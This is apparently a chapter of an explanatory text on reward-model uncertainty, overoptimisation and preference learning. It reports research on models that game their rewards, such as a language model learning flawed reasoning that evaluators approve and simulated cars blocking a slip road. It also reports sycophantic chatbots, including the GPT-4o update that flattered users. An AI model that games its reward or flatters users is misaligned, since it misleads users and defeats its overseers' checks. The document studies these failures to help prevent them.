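The uncertainty estimate can be high for reasons unrelated to quality. Training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores, so two reward models can make the same prediction for every comparison even if one scores every answer 3 points higher. Their scores then have a standard deviation of 2.1 on every answer, and a rule that avoids all answers above a fixed level of uncertainty might avoid everything. To prevent this, the ensembles tested in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, use an extra training term that keeps scores centred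 on zero.

Labels also leave out how confident the labeler was. A labeler who is 51% sure records the same choice as one who is 99% sure. Hahami and colleagues name this as a cause of poor uncertainty estimates, and they suggest recording confidence as well, for example by asking an AI labeler for it.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Caution can backfire when the reward models in an ensemble agree on a wrong score. Suppose five reward models all overrate a false answer that sounds authoritative. Its true reward is 0, but their scores average 3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A correct but unusual answer has a true reward of 2.5, and their scores for it average 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average gives 2.8 for the false answer and 1.5 for the correct one, which widens the false answer's lead from 0.5 to 1.3. With β = 1 and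 a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, this caution reduces how often the trained policy gives the correct answer from 38% to 21%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this by splitting each model's error into a part $c$ that all $J$ models share and an independent part $u_j$ of its own. If the models have no other differences in how they score a prompt, then

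$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The shared error does not appear in the disagreement between models, and adding more models does not reduce it. The scores alone cannot reveal it, because they would be exactly the same if the false answer were really worth 3, so someone has to check some answers by other means.

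The same analysis shows how many independent models an ensemble is worth. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, the number is

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Afrin and Shihab measured an ensemble of four language-model judges and reward models as worth about 1.5 independent models. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that level even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

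They also tested whether cautious ways of combining scores lead to better choices. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and five models scored them. They picked a correct answer for 12 problems when they chose by the plain mean, and for 13 when they chose by the minimum or by an uncertainty penalty. A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer for 44. Averaging the five scores worked slightly better than using a single model, on average, but extra caution added nothing measurable. However, the model that wrote the answers was very weak, and a stronger one might give a different result.

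When evaluators share errors, longer training can also make a model worse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators first became more accurate at maths. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because it had found patterns of bad reasoning that most of the evaluators approved.

### Penalties larger than any plausible error

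Suppose ten reward models score an answer, eight of them at 2 and two at −1. The mean is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6, so the variance penalty gives

$$\tilde r = 1.4 - \frac{1.6}{2\beta} = 1.4 - \frac{0.8}{\beta}$$

For any β below one third, this is less than −1, the lowest score any of the ten models gave. The exact formula behind the penalty, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, cannot fall below the lowest score, because the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ cannot exceed its largest value.

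| β | Variance penalty | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | −2.60 | −0.68 |
| 0.1 | −6.60 | −0.84 |

Suppose all ten models score a second answer at −2, at least 1 point below the score each gives the first. At β = 0.2, the variance penalty still ranks the first answer lower, at −2.6 against −2. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, the trained policy gives the worse answer about 95% of the time, whereas the exact formula would make it give the better answer more than 99% of the time. A developer can prevent this reversal by never letting the penalty push an answer's score below the lowest score any model in the ensemble gives that answer.

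Planning for the worst case can discard useful information even when the worst case is calculated exactly. Suppose two answers score 1 and 0, and an adversary may change the scores by 2 points in total. The policy with the best worst-case reward picks each answer half the time, ignoring which one scored higher. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is how much less reward the policy gets than the best policy for the same changed scores. In this example, their policy picks the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time.

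A held-out reward model, standing in for the true objective, scored language models trained with both kinds of caution. Training for the worst-case reward reached a peak score of 0.79, about 45% below the regret version's 1.43. Two standard methods peaked at 1.20 and 1.27. These are peak scores, so we can't tell from them which model would have declined least with further training.

### Staying close to a flawed reference

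A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the behaviour the reward model was trained on, where that model's predictions are more accurate. But it also limits how much the policy can learn, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. And it doesn't discourage bad behaviour that the reference policy already shows and the reward model scores highly.

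Suppose 40% of a reference model's answers are correct, 10% are wrong but accepted by an automatic checker, and the checker rejects the other 50%. Accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected ones earn 0, so the best policy multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and wrongly accepted ones by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before rescaling.

| β | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
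|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 18% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 12% | 38% |

One in five accepted answers is wrong at every β, so the stronger penalty reduces the number of wrong and correct accepted answers by the same proportion.

Real training does not follow this formula exactly, and Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show in *Wrong the Same Way* that the difference can help. They trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. Before this training, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the problems. When the accepted wrong answer differed from problem to problem, training lowered this share to 2.5%. The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so rejecting an answer on some problems made the network less likely to give it on the others. A KL penalty strong enough to preserve the original mix of accepted answers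 would have prevented this improvement.

When the checker accepted the same wrong answer to all 64 problems, the average share was 16%, and individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With the learning rate tripled, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Staying close to the reference would have helped there. The right β therefore depends on whether the checker's mistakes are isolated or widespread, which cannot be determined from its overall error rate.

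### Can early caution make later training worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that caution in one stage of training can increase overoptimisation in the next. They used DPO to train three versions of Qwen3-14B, an open language model, with β set to 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. A higher β keeps the model closer to its reference model. They then trained each version on maths problems to maximise the average score from three small reward models, and tracked how many answers were correct.

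The damage was the total amount, over the whole run, by which the learned reward exceeded the accuracy, after each was divided by its starting value. It came to 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, with the highest figure for the most cautious version. The proposed explanation is that caution leaves the model with a narrow range of answers, or low *entropy*, that the reward models disagree about those answers, and that the next stage of training exploits the reward models' errors.

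The evidence for the perfect ordering is much weaker than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They report it as statistically significant, with a probability below 5% of arising by chance, but three numbers can fall in only six orders, so chance would produce this one a sixth of the time. The results also have no error bars.

The explanation's first step, that entropy falls as β rises, also fails. Entropy was between about 0.81 and 0.82 at all three levels of caution, and it rose slightly in later training for the most cautious model. The proof given for this step actually leads to the opposite conclusion, that entropy rises with β. In the headland example, too, a higher β makes the choice between the routes more even.

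The comparison varied the second stage's KL penalty along with the first stage's β, because the penalty's strength was proportional to β. The most cautious version therefore had a KL coefficient nearly eight times that of the least cautious one, before an adjustment for how far each policy had moved.

The damage measure is doubtful. In the run with the lowest β, the difference between the two normalised scores reached about −3 million. This would happen if the measured accuracy started at zero and later reached about 36%, because the formula would then divide 0.36 by the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A large negative difference would mean that the model had improved, and the measure counts it as no damage. The low total of 31.1 may therefore come from an unlucky starting batch.

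In one set of runs, the most cautious starting point did not protect the model later. The reward models also disagreed slightly more about the more cautious versions' answers, although those answers were closer to the reward models' training data. These results are a reason to test for overoptimisation again after every stage, but they don't justify the recommended ceiling of β = 1.082, which comes from fitting a three-parameter curve to three points.

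### Learning from fixed data without pessimism

When an agent learns from recordings and cannot collect more, the usual advice is to penalise whatever the recordings do not cover. Ni, Derman and colleagues tried a Bayesian alternative called NEUBAY (*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, 2026). It learns 100 models of the environment that all fit the recordings but differ elsewhere. The agent trains for the best average return across them and remembers what has happened so far, so it can work out during use which models are right.

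The simplest example is a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The recordings cover only the first machine, which gives 1 point half the time. An agent with a large uncertainty penalty always plays that machine and earns 50 points on average. Another agent tries the second machine for ten rounds and then stays with the better one. If the second machine gives a point 90% of the time, this agent earns about 90 points. If it gives a point 10% of the time, the agent earns about 46. The agent therefore risks about 4 points to gain about 40, but the loss is this small only because a bad round does no lasting harm, whereas an agent that tests an unknown cliff path may fall and be unable to try again.

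Dropping the penalty creates a problem in training, since the agent tends to overrate actions that the recordings lack. NEUBAY counters this with long imagined runs, which reduce the weight of guesses about later rewards. The estimated return of an action is the sum of $H$ imagined rewards plus a guess about everything after them, and the guess has weight $\gamma^H$. With a discount factor of 0.99, that weight is 95% after 5 steps and 8% after 256. Errors in the imagined world build up over a long run, so the run stops when the 100 models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recordings. The method still uses uncertainty, but to decide when to end a run rather than to lower the reward. A stricter stopping rule made the runs much shorter, and the average score on 12 walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

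NEUBAY set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, but the best cautious methods had higher averages on all four groups of tasks. They averaged 83.6 to NEUBAY's 80.1 on the 12 walking and running tasks, and 64.9 to NEUBAY's 28.8 in mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross. Data quality explains much of the pattern. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour and 5 of 7 with mediocre but varied behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 with mediocre and narrow behaviour.

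Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to their own method and varied its strength, which isolates the effect of caution better than a comparison between different algorithms:

| Penalty strength | Walking and running, D4RL | Walking and running, NeoRL | Robot hand | Ant mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
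| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

The last two columns leave out tasks on which the agent scored about zero. A mild penalty made almost no difference in the first column and ruined the maze results. Averages also hide large differences between tasks. On one dataset for a hopping robot, for example, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

These scores measure only return, so they do not show whether the agents without a penalty did more harm. Ni and colleagues also tuned two other settings for each dataset by trying the agents in the real environment, as is usual on these benchmarks. A developer who uses recordings because trials are dangerous could not tune the settings this way. The researchers suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

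### Choosing the level

The most useful evidence is a set of true outcomes not used in training, such as maths answers checked against a key or crossings that someone watched to the end. A second AI judge is a poor substitute because, as Afrin and Shihab prove, its random mistakes cannot be distinguished from an error shared by every model in the ensemble. Two held-out judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite ways.

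With true outcomes or fresh labels, developers can test whether the uncertainty estimates mean anything. The standard test groups $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by their predicted probability and compares each bin's average prediction $\bar p_m$ with the observed frequency $f_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|f_m - \bar p_m\big|$$

The *expected calibration error* groups comparisons by the reward model's predicted probability and averages the gap between that probability and how often labelers chose the answer, weighting each group by its share of the data. If the model gives answers a 90% chance of winning and labelers choose them 80% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.1. *RewardUQ* also tests the uncertainty ranges around the scores by counting confident errors, where the ranges of two answers do not overlap but the model ranks them in the wrong order. In detailed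 tests of two model sizes, all the methods had calibration errors below 0.1 on a standard benchmark, and none was consistently best. For some methods, starting from a language model already tuned to predict preferences mattered more than the choice of method.

A reward model that does well on a benchmark may do worse during training, because training changes the answers it has to score. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) therefore reports calibration error on the trained model's own answers, with 25,600 per run checked against an answer key. The error was 0.074 for the proposed reward and 0.141 for an ordinary AI judge. The proposed reward's average also never exceeded the model's true accuracy, so there was no sign of overoptimisation.

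Prinster and colleagues go further and calculate the level of caution from the harm that people will accept. Their method needs a safe policy, records of what happened under it, and a new policy trained for reward. It limits each action's probability to a multiple $c$ of its probability under the safe policy:

$$\pi_c(a) \propto \min\big\{\pi_{\text{new}}(a),\; c\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a)\big\}$$

A small $c$ gives the safe policy and a large $c$ gives the new policy. The method starts at the lowest $c$ and raises it, stopping before a deliberately high estimate of the harm exceeds the limit.

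Suppose the safe policy on the headland took the short route on 200 of 1,000 crossings and fell on 20 of them, while the new policy would take that route almost always. The limit is falls on 4% of crossings. To estimate the harm of a policy that takes the short route 40% of the time, the method counts each recorded short crossing twice and each long one three quarters of a time, which gives 40 falls in 1,000. It then adds one imaginary fall with the largest weight, making 42 in 1,002, or 4.2%. This is slightly over the limit, so the method settles on taking the short route about 38% of the time, for an average score of 83.8 points. With only 100 recorded crossings and 2 falls, it would allow 27%, for a score of 82.7, so more data from the safe policy reduces the reward gap without loosening the limit.

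The guarantee covers average harm across all situations, apart from a small term that depends on how much a single record can change $c$. It doesn't cover each situation separately, and it can fail if the situations change, for example when winter brings stronger wind.

Developers should also measure return and harm at several settings, with repeated training runs at each, and plot one against the other. Some settings will give both lower return and more harm than others, as protecting only the worst 5% of outcomes did in the Ant robot task. Some caution can also improve results. When Prinster and colleagues used a small language model to design sequences under constraints, over 80% of its proposals eventually broke the constraints when no limits were set. Moderate limits led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

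The developer should measure the final return and harm on data that was not used to choose the caution setting. If ten settings all lead to falls on 4% of crossings, and the developer tests each on 1,000 crossings, the lowest measured rate will be about 3% by luck.

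## Whether preference data reflect the right objective

A developer can measure return and harm precisely and still not know whether a cautious agent is doing what people want. In the headland example, an agent that always goes inland scores 80 points per crossing, 10 fewer than it could. The score may leave out the damage a fall does, the agent may be too cautious, or the labels may have been misleading. The agent's route and score are the same in all three cases, so the developer cannot tell from the gap alone which explanation is right.

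### Tests that separate the explanations

To find out, the developer has to change the training or measure something new. The table gives the expected result of each of four tests if only one explanation is true.

| Test | Score leaves out harm | Agent is too cautious | Labels are misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell labelers the odds and everything that follows a fall | They still choose the long route | They choose the short route, as before | They switch to the short route |
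| Retrain the agent on synthetic labels made from the score | It takes the short route | It still goes inland | It takes the short route |
| Ask labelers for their reasons | They name a real harm that the score omits | They give good reasons for the short route | They name a danger that is absent or exaggerated |
| Record what happens after each crossing | The harm avoided is worth more than 10 points per crossing | It is worth less | It is worth less |

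Retraining the agent on synthetic labels, which are computed from the score, tests whether the training method is too cautious. It is if the labels favour the short route and the agent still goes inland. Otherwise the cause is in the score or the human labels. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments included this comparison and showed that human labels had made one agent passive by punishing deaths. However, synthetic labels omit whatever the score omits, so a difference between the two kinds of label shows that people's judgements differ from the score, but not which is right.

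The developer can determine whether the score was wrong from outcomes that neither the score nor the labels recorded, such as repair bills. If the bills show that a fall does more than the break-even 100 points of damage, the score was wrong. If the damage is smaller, the developer has to examine the labels and the agent.

A few clips may not include a fall, so the developer should also tell labelers how likely a fall is. The developer can easily collect labelers' reasons for their preferences, but people can be wrong about why they like something, as research on flattering chatbots shows.

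### When people prefer the harmful answer

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or avoid challenging them when criticism would be more useful. Users may prefer this behaviour even when it is harmful, so a chatbot that avoids it may get lower ratings for better advice. Developers may also use these ratings both to train the chatbot and to evaluate it, in which case the same error affects both.

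OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several already used in training. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

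Adding new signals to a reward can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 2 points lower on each of two new signals. If one new signal gets 20% of the weight and the main signal keeps the rest, the honest answer still leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If both new signals get 20%, the flattering answer leads by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2.

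Before the update's release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither statement gives a separate measurement of the thumbs ratings' effect, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

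*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two controlled experiments that measured how much people like flattering answers and how the answers affect them. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how average ratings changed when the AI took the user's side.

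| Rating | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they had behaved rightly | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the other AI, so asking them for their reasons would not have exposed the problem.

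The live experiment compared support only with blame, so it cannot show how either differs from neutral advice. No one independently judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. A single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from their comparison chatbot, which blamed the user, although the two teams measured different things.

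After longer use, people with a flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with a neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot used it every other day for three weeks. At the end, users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one. This difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure. Users of the flattering chatbot did not spend less time with other people.

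In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose the flattering one as the one they most wanted to keep using. A developer who trained on those choices would get a flattering chatbot, because people choose after a short conversation, but the loss of satisfaction appears over weeks. Labelers make the same mistake when a clip ends before the fall.

People may also dislike accuracy when it comes with disagreement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and challenged its correct answers. It was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to be very agreeable. About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of these versions or a mildly agreeable one, and another 198 used them for feedback on emails. Participants rated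 the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the version people used did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. With about 50 people per version in each study, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

Users often fail to notice how flattery affects their work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices solved problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots. When the less sycophantic chatbot disagreed with one participant's mistaken theory, the participant kept the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable. Training on that rating would have pushed the model towards agreeing with users' mistakes.

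*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best counter-evidence. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing, forecasting and sharing money. Before each decision they said which way they were leaning. Some then consulted an ordinary chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet chatbot users who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. On tasks with a right answer, chatbot users' accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The chatbot's information apparently affected decisions more than its flattery did.

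A more sycophantic version brought people together less, so flattery still had an effect, but participants also found that version less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain likewise found no significant gain in approval when they made the model more agreeable than its default. Approval therefore seems to rise with flattery up to about the level of ordinary models, then level off or fall. There is good evidence that ratings can favour agreement over accuracy, but the evidence that flattery leaves people worse off is more mixed and depends on whether flattery is compared with honest advice or with no advice.

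### Repairing the score and the labels

If a score leaves something out, developers can keep it and train a correction. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a hand-written reward and adds a learned term $g$. It trains an agent on the current reward, asks for comparisons between that agent's runs and those of a reference policy, updates $g$ and repeats. Each update minimises

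$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\hat r + g) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{avg}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{avg}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The $\lambda_1$ term discourages changes to the hand-written reward $\hat r$ where it already ranks a pair as the labeler does. Where they disagree, the $\lambda_2$ term discourages changes to the preferred run's reward, so training mostly lowers the rejected run's reward. Both weights shrink over time in case the hand-written reward is wrong in other ways.

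One test simulated self-driving cars on a highway, with average speed as the hand-written reward. The cars learned to block a slip road to stop others merging and slowing the traffic. Comparisons with ordinary driving showed that this was unwanted, and the correction lowered the reward for blocking. Across four tasks, which also included insulin doses and pandemic rules, the method matched or beat every alternative within the available number of labels. However, a program generated the labels from the true reward, so the results show that good labels can repair a bad reward but don't establish whether people would supply them. In the insulin task, very long training on the repaired reward made performance worse.

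This method could miss a case like the headland. The score ranks a safe short crossing above a long one, and a long one above a fall. Labelers who judge each run by how it ended would agree with every ranking, even if a fall causes 150 points of uncounted damage, so their labels would give the method little basis for changing anything. The method would work if labelers instead judged the decision to take the short route, because they would then prefer the long route even when the short crossing ended safely. The guarantee that the final agent is at least as good as the reference policy assumes error-free labels of this second kind, but the experiments used noisy labels based on total reward.

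Labels can also record why a person prefers something. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a car-racing game that awards 10 points for each new piece of track and deducts 1 for leaving the road. They first trained a simulator on 600 recorded games. A person then drove in the simulator for about five minutes, sometimes badly on purpose, which supplied examples of danger without harming anyone.

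For each of 500 pairs of short clips, the labeler said whether each clip was safe and chose the better one only if both were safe. Training treated a safe clip as certain to be preferred to an unsafe one, but when both were safe, it gave the chosen clip only a 75% chance of being preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 75% chance corresponds to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite score difference corresponds to certainty, so training keeps pushing the scores of safe and unsafe clips further apart.

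The resulting car slowed down for bends and rarely left the road. Over ten test drives each, it scored lower ($p$ = 0.006) and spent less time on the grass ($p$ = 0.02) than a car trained on ordinary preference labels that allowed ties. With a second person's labels, the car averaged 2,086 points and never touched the grass. An agent trained directly on the game's score averaged around 2,800 points but spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training. Caution does not explain all of the difference in score, because the car trained on human labels also had to plan with an imperfect simulator.

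The extra questions added less than a second per comparison, and the two labelers agreed on 287 of the 293 pairs involving danger that both answered. Their agreement matters because the method depends heavily on the answers about danger. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about safe clips, the car's score fell only slightly. The method tolerated errors in up to 10% of the answers about danger but broke down beyond 15%.

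The paper also claims to prove that these labels make a reward model put safety first, but the proof shows only that safety labels influence the model more strongly while its predictions are uncertain. The planner adds up predicted reward over many steps, so enough small gains could still outweigh one danger.

The method also ignores how likely an accident is. For hazards such as cliffs, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest treating anything close to the edge as unsafe. The agent on the headland would then probably go inland whether the short route led to a fall once in ten crossings or once in a thousand. The stated reason shows why the agent gives up reward, but someone still has to decide whether that reason is good enough.

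### Are preferences the right target?

Both repairs assume that people's preferences are the right target, provided that developers collect them well. On this view, an AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible, and with a group if it satisfies their combined preferences. A careful version counts only the preferences people would have if they were well informed. Under this version, a preference for flattery is a fault in the data, because someone who knew that a chatbot would take their side whatever they had done might well ask for an honest one.

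Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often when they have to choose, so more information may not reveal an existing preference. Some values may also have no common scale. A user can want both comfort and candour without a fixed trade-off between them, but a reward model has to assign one. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, doesn't help here because it describes how to pursue preferences, not which ones are acceptable.

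Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms that suit their social roles and are agreed on by the people affected, instead of human preferences. A general assistant would aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, and other systems would have other standards. They still support using learned rewards in narrow tasks where people are willing to measure everything on one scale, as they might when weighing points against repair bills.

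A defender of preferences can reply that norms come from people's judgements too. If kindness and candour conflict, someone has to rank them, and that ranking looks a lot like a preference. An assistant that overrides a well-informed user because of its role is also paternalistic.

Preferring something differs from judging that a role requires it, and this is the best answer to the first point. A person may enjoy flattery and still think that a good adviser would not flatter. The chatbot experiments support this distinction. In Ibrahim and colleagues' test, people who chose the flattering chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. In an international survey cited by Naveed and Fain, people who described what they wanted from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Developers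 could therefore ask labelers which answer a good adviser would give, as well as which one they prefer.

The charge of paternalism is harder to answer, particularly when only the user is at risk. A written norm is also not enough. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update came out, but compliance was not a condition of release.

### Whose attitude to risk?

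Two people can agree on every value and probability and still want an agent to act differently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are choosing between two restaurants. Both value dinner at the popular one more than twice as much as dinner at the mediocre one. The popular restaurant has a 50% chance of a free table, and the mediocre one is certain to have one. Nate takes the chance, but Kate chooses the certain table. An AI assistant that had only their values and the odds to go on would have to make the same booking for both.

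It is tempting to put this difference into the reward by giving some outcomes lower scores. A famous set of choices from 1953, which Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss, shows that this does not always work:

| Option | Possible results |
|---|---|
| A | $1 million for certain |
| B | $5 million (10%), $1 million (89%) or nothing (1%) |
| C | $1 million (11%) or nothing (89%) |
| D | $5 million (10%) or nothing (90%) |

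Most people prefer A to B and D to C. Suppose an agent gives no money a score of 0, $1 million a score of 1 and $5 million a score of $v$. Preferring A to B means $1 > 0.89 + 0.1v$, so $v$ is less than 1.1. Preferring D to C means $0.1v > 0.11$, so $v$ is more than 1.1. An agent that gives each amount of money a fixed score and maximises the average score therefore cannot make both choices, however many labels its developers collect. To match these users, it needs a rule under which the weight of one outcome can depend on the gamble's other possible outcomes.

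Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to decide which attitude to risk an agent should have. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies the user's attitude. An *off-the-shelf tool* has an attitude that its developer sets or tightly limits. On the headland, a proxy for someone who cares about the average outcome takes the short route, while a proxy for someone who cares about the worst fifth of outcomes goes inland. Whether the 10-point gap is a mistake therefore depends on the user.

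A developer's view of risk may be a poor default. Over 1,000 independent short crossings, the total averages 90,000 points with a standard deviation of only about 950, so a company that runs all of them is almost certain to beat the 80,000 points it would get from 1,000 long routes. But a user who crosses once has a 10% chance of falling. This calculation also understates the company's risk if one software fault could make many agents fall on the same day.

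People other than the user may also bear the loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that reckless agents could threaten society and leave nobody accountable for the harm. Developers also have legal, reputational and moral reasons to limit the risks their agents take. A sensible arrangement would be to follow the user's attitude to risk when the user bears the loss, start from a moderately cautious default while that attitude is unknown, and set firm limits wherever others could be hurt.

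Learning the user's attitude to risk is itself difficult. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that some ways of measuring it are much more reliable than others, and that hypothetical choices do not predict real ones. Preferences between clips are usually hypothetical, since the labeler never has to take the risk shown.

### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

Errors in an agent's objective matter more as the agent becomes more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents with *consequentialist* objectives, meaning that their reward depends only on outcomes. The paper points out that an untrained robot acting at random would probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot pursuing a random objective might rearrange the whole world. It calls a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, set between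 the values of these two outcomes.

Their main theorem says how much information about people's wishes the objective must contain for a highly capable agent to stay above that threshold:

$$\text{information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, v_0\big)$$

Here $v_0$ is slightly above the value of pursuing an unrelated objective. The divergence compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $v_0$. A capable agent has some probability of being able to bring about each specific outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and $p$ is the highest of these probabilities. If $p$ is tiny, the designer has to identify a huge number of acceptable outcomes, because the agent won't be able to reach most of them.

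With $V^\dagger$ = 0.5 and $v_0$ = 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. One choice between two clips supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons, whereas the Atari agents of 2017 were trained on 5,500 per game.

The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance and that the agent knows its environment well enough to find the best policy for that objective. It also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the values of the others and of which outcomes the agent can reach. The independence between values is the most doubtful assumption, since anyone who knows that falling off one cliff is bad can infer that falling off other cliffs is bad too.

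Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and all outcomes within a group have the same value. They argue that $p$ would stay tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally easy to reach. That is plausible when the outcomes in a group are nearly identical, but an agent has many more ways to reach a broad group. If $p$ rose to one half, the requirement in the example would fall to about 5 bits. The danger depends on whether people's wishes can be described in broad categories that a capable agent can reliably satisfy.

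Limiting the agent also helps. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even an objective with very little information can lead to better results than untrained behaviour if the agent is trained with a strong enough KL penalty. The penalty keeps people safe by making the agent earn less of its learned reward than it could. The proof shows that a suitable objective and penalty exist, but not how to find them.

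The theorem does not cover agents that keep learning what people want while they act, a solution Marklund and colleagues consider promising. It also does not cover objectives that apply directly to actions, such as a rule against deceiving users. A drawback of such objectives is that a designer can't approve each step of a cure that nobody has found, even though the designer could reward an agent for curing the disease without knowing how to do it.
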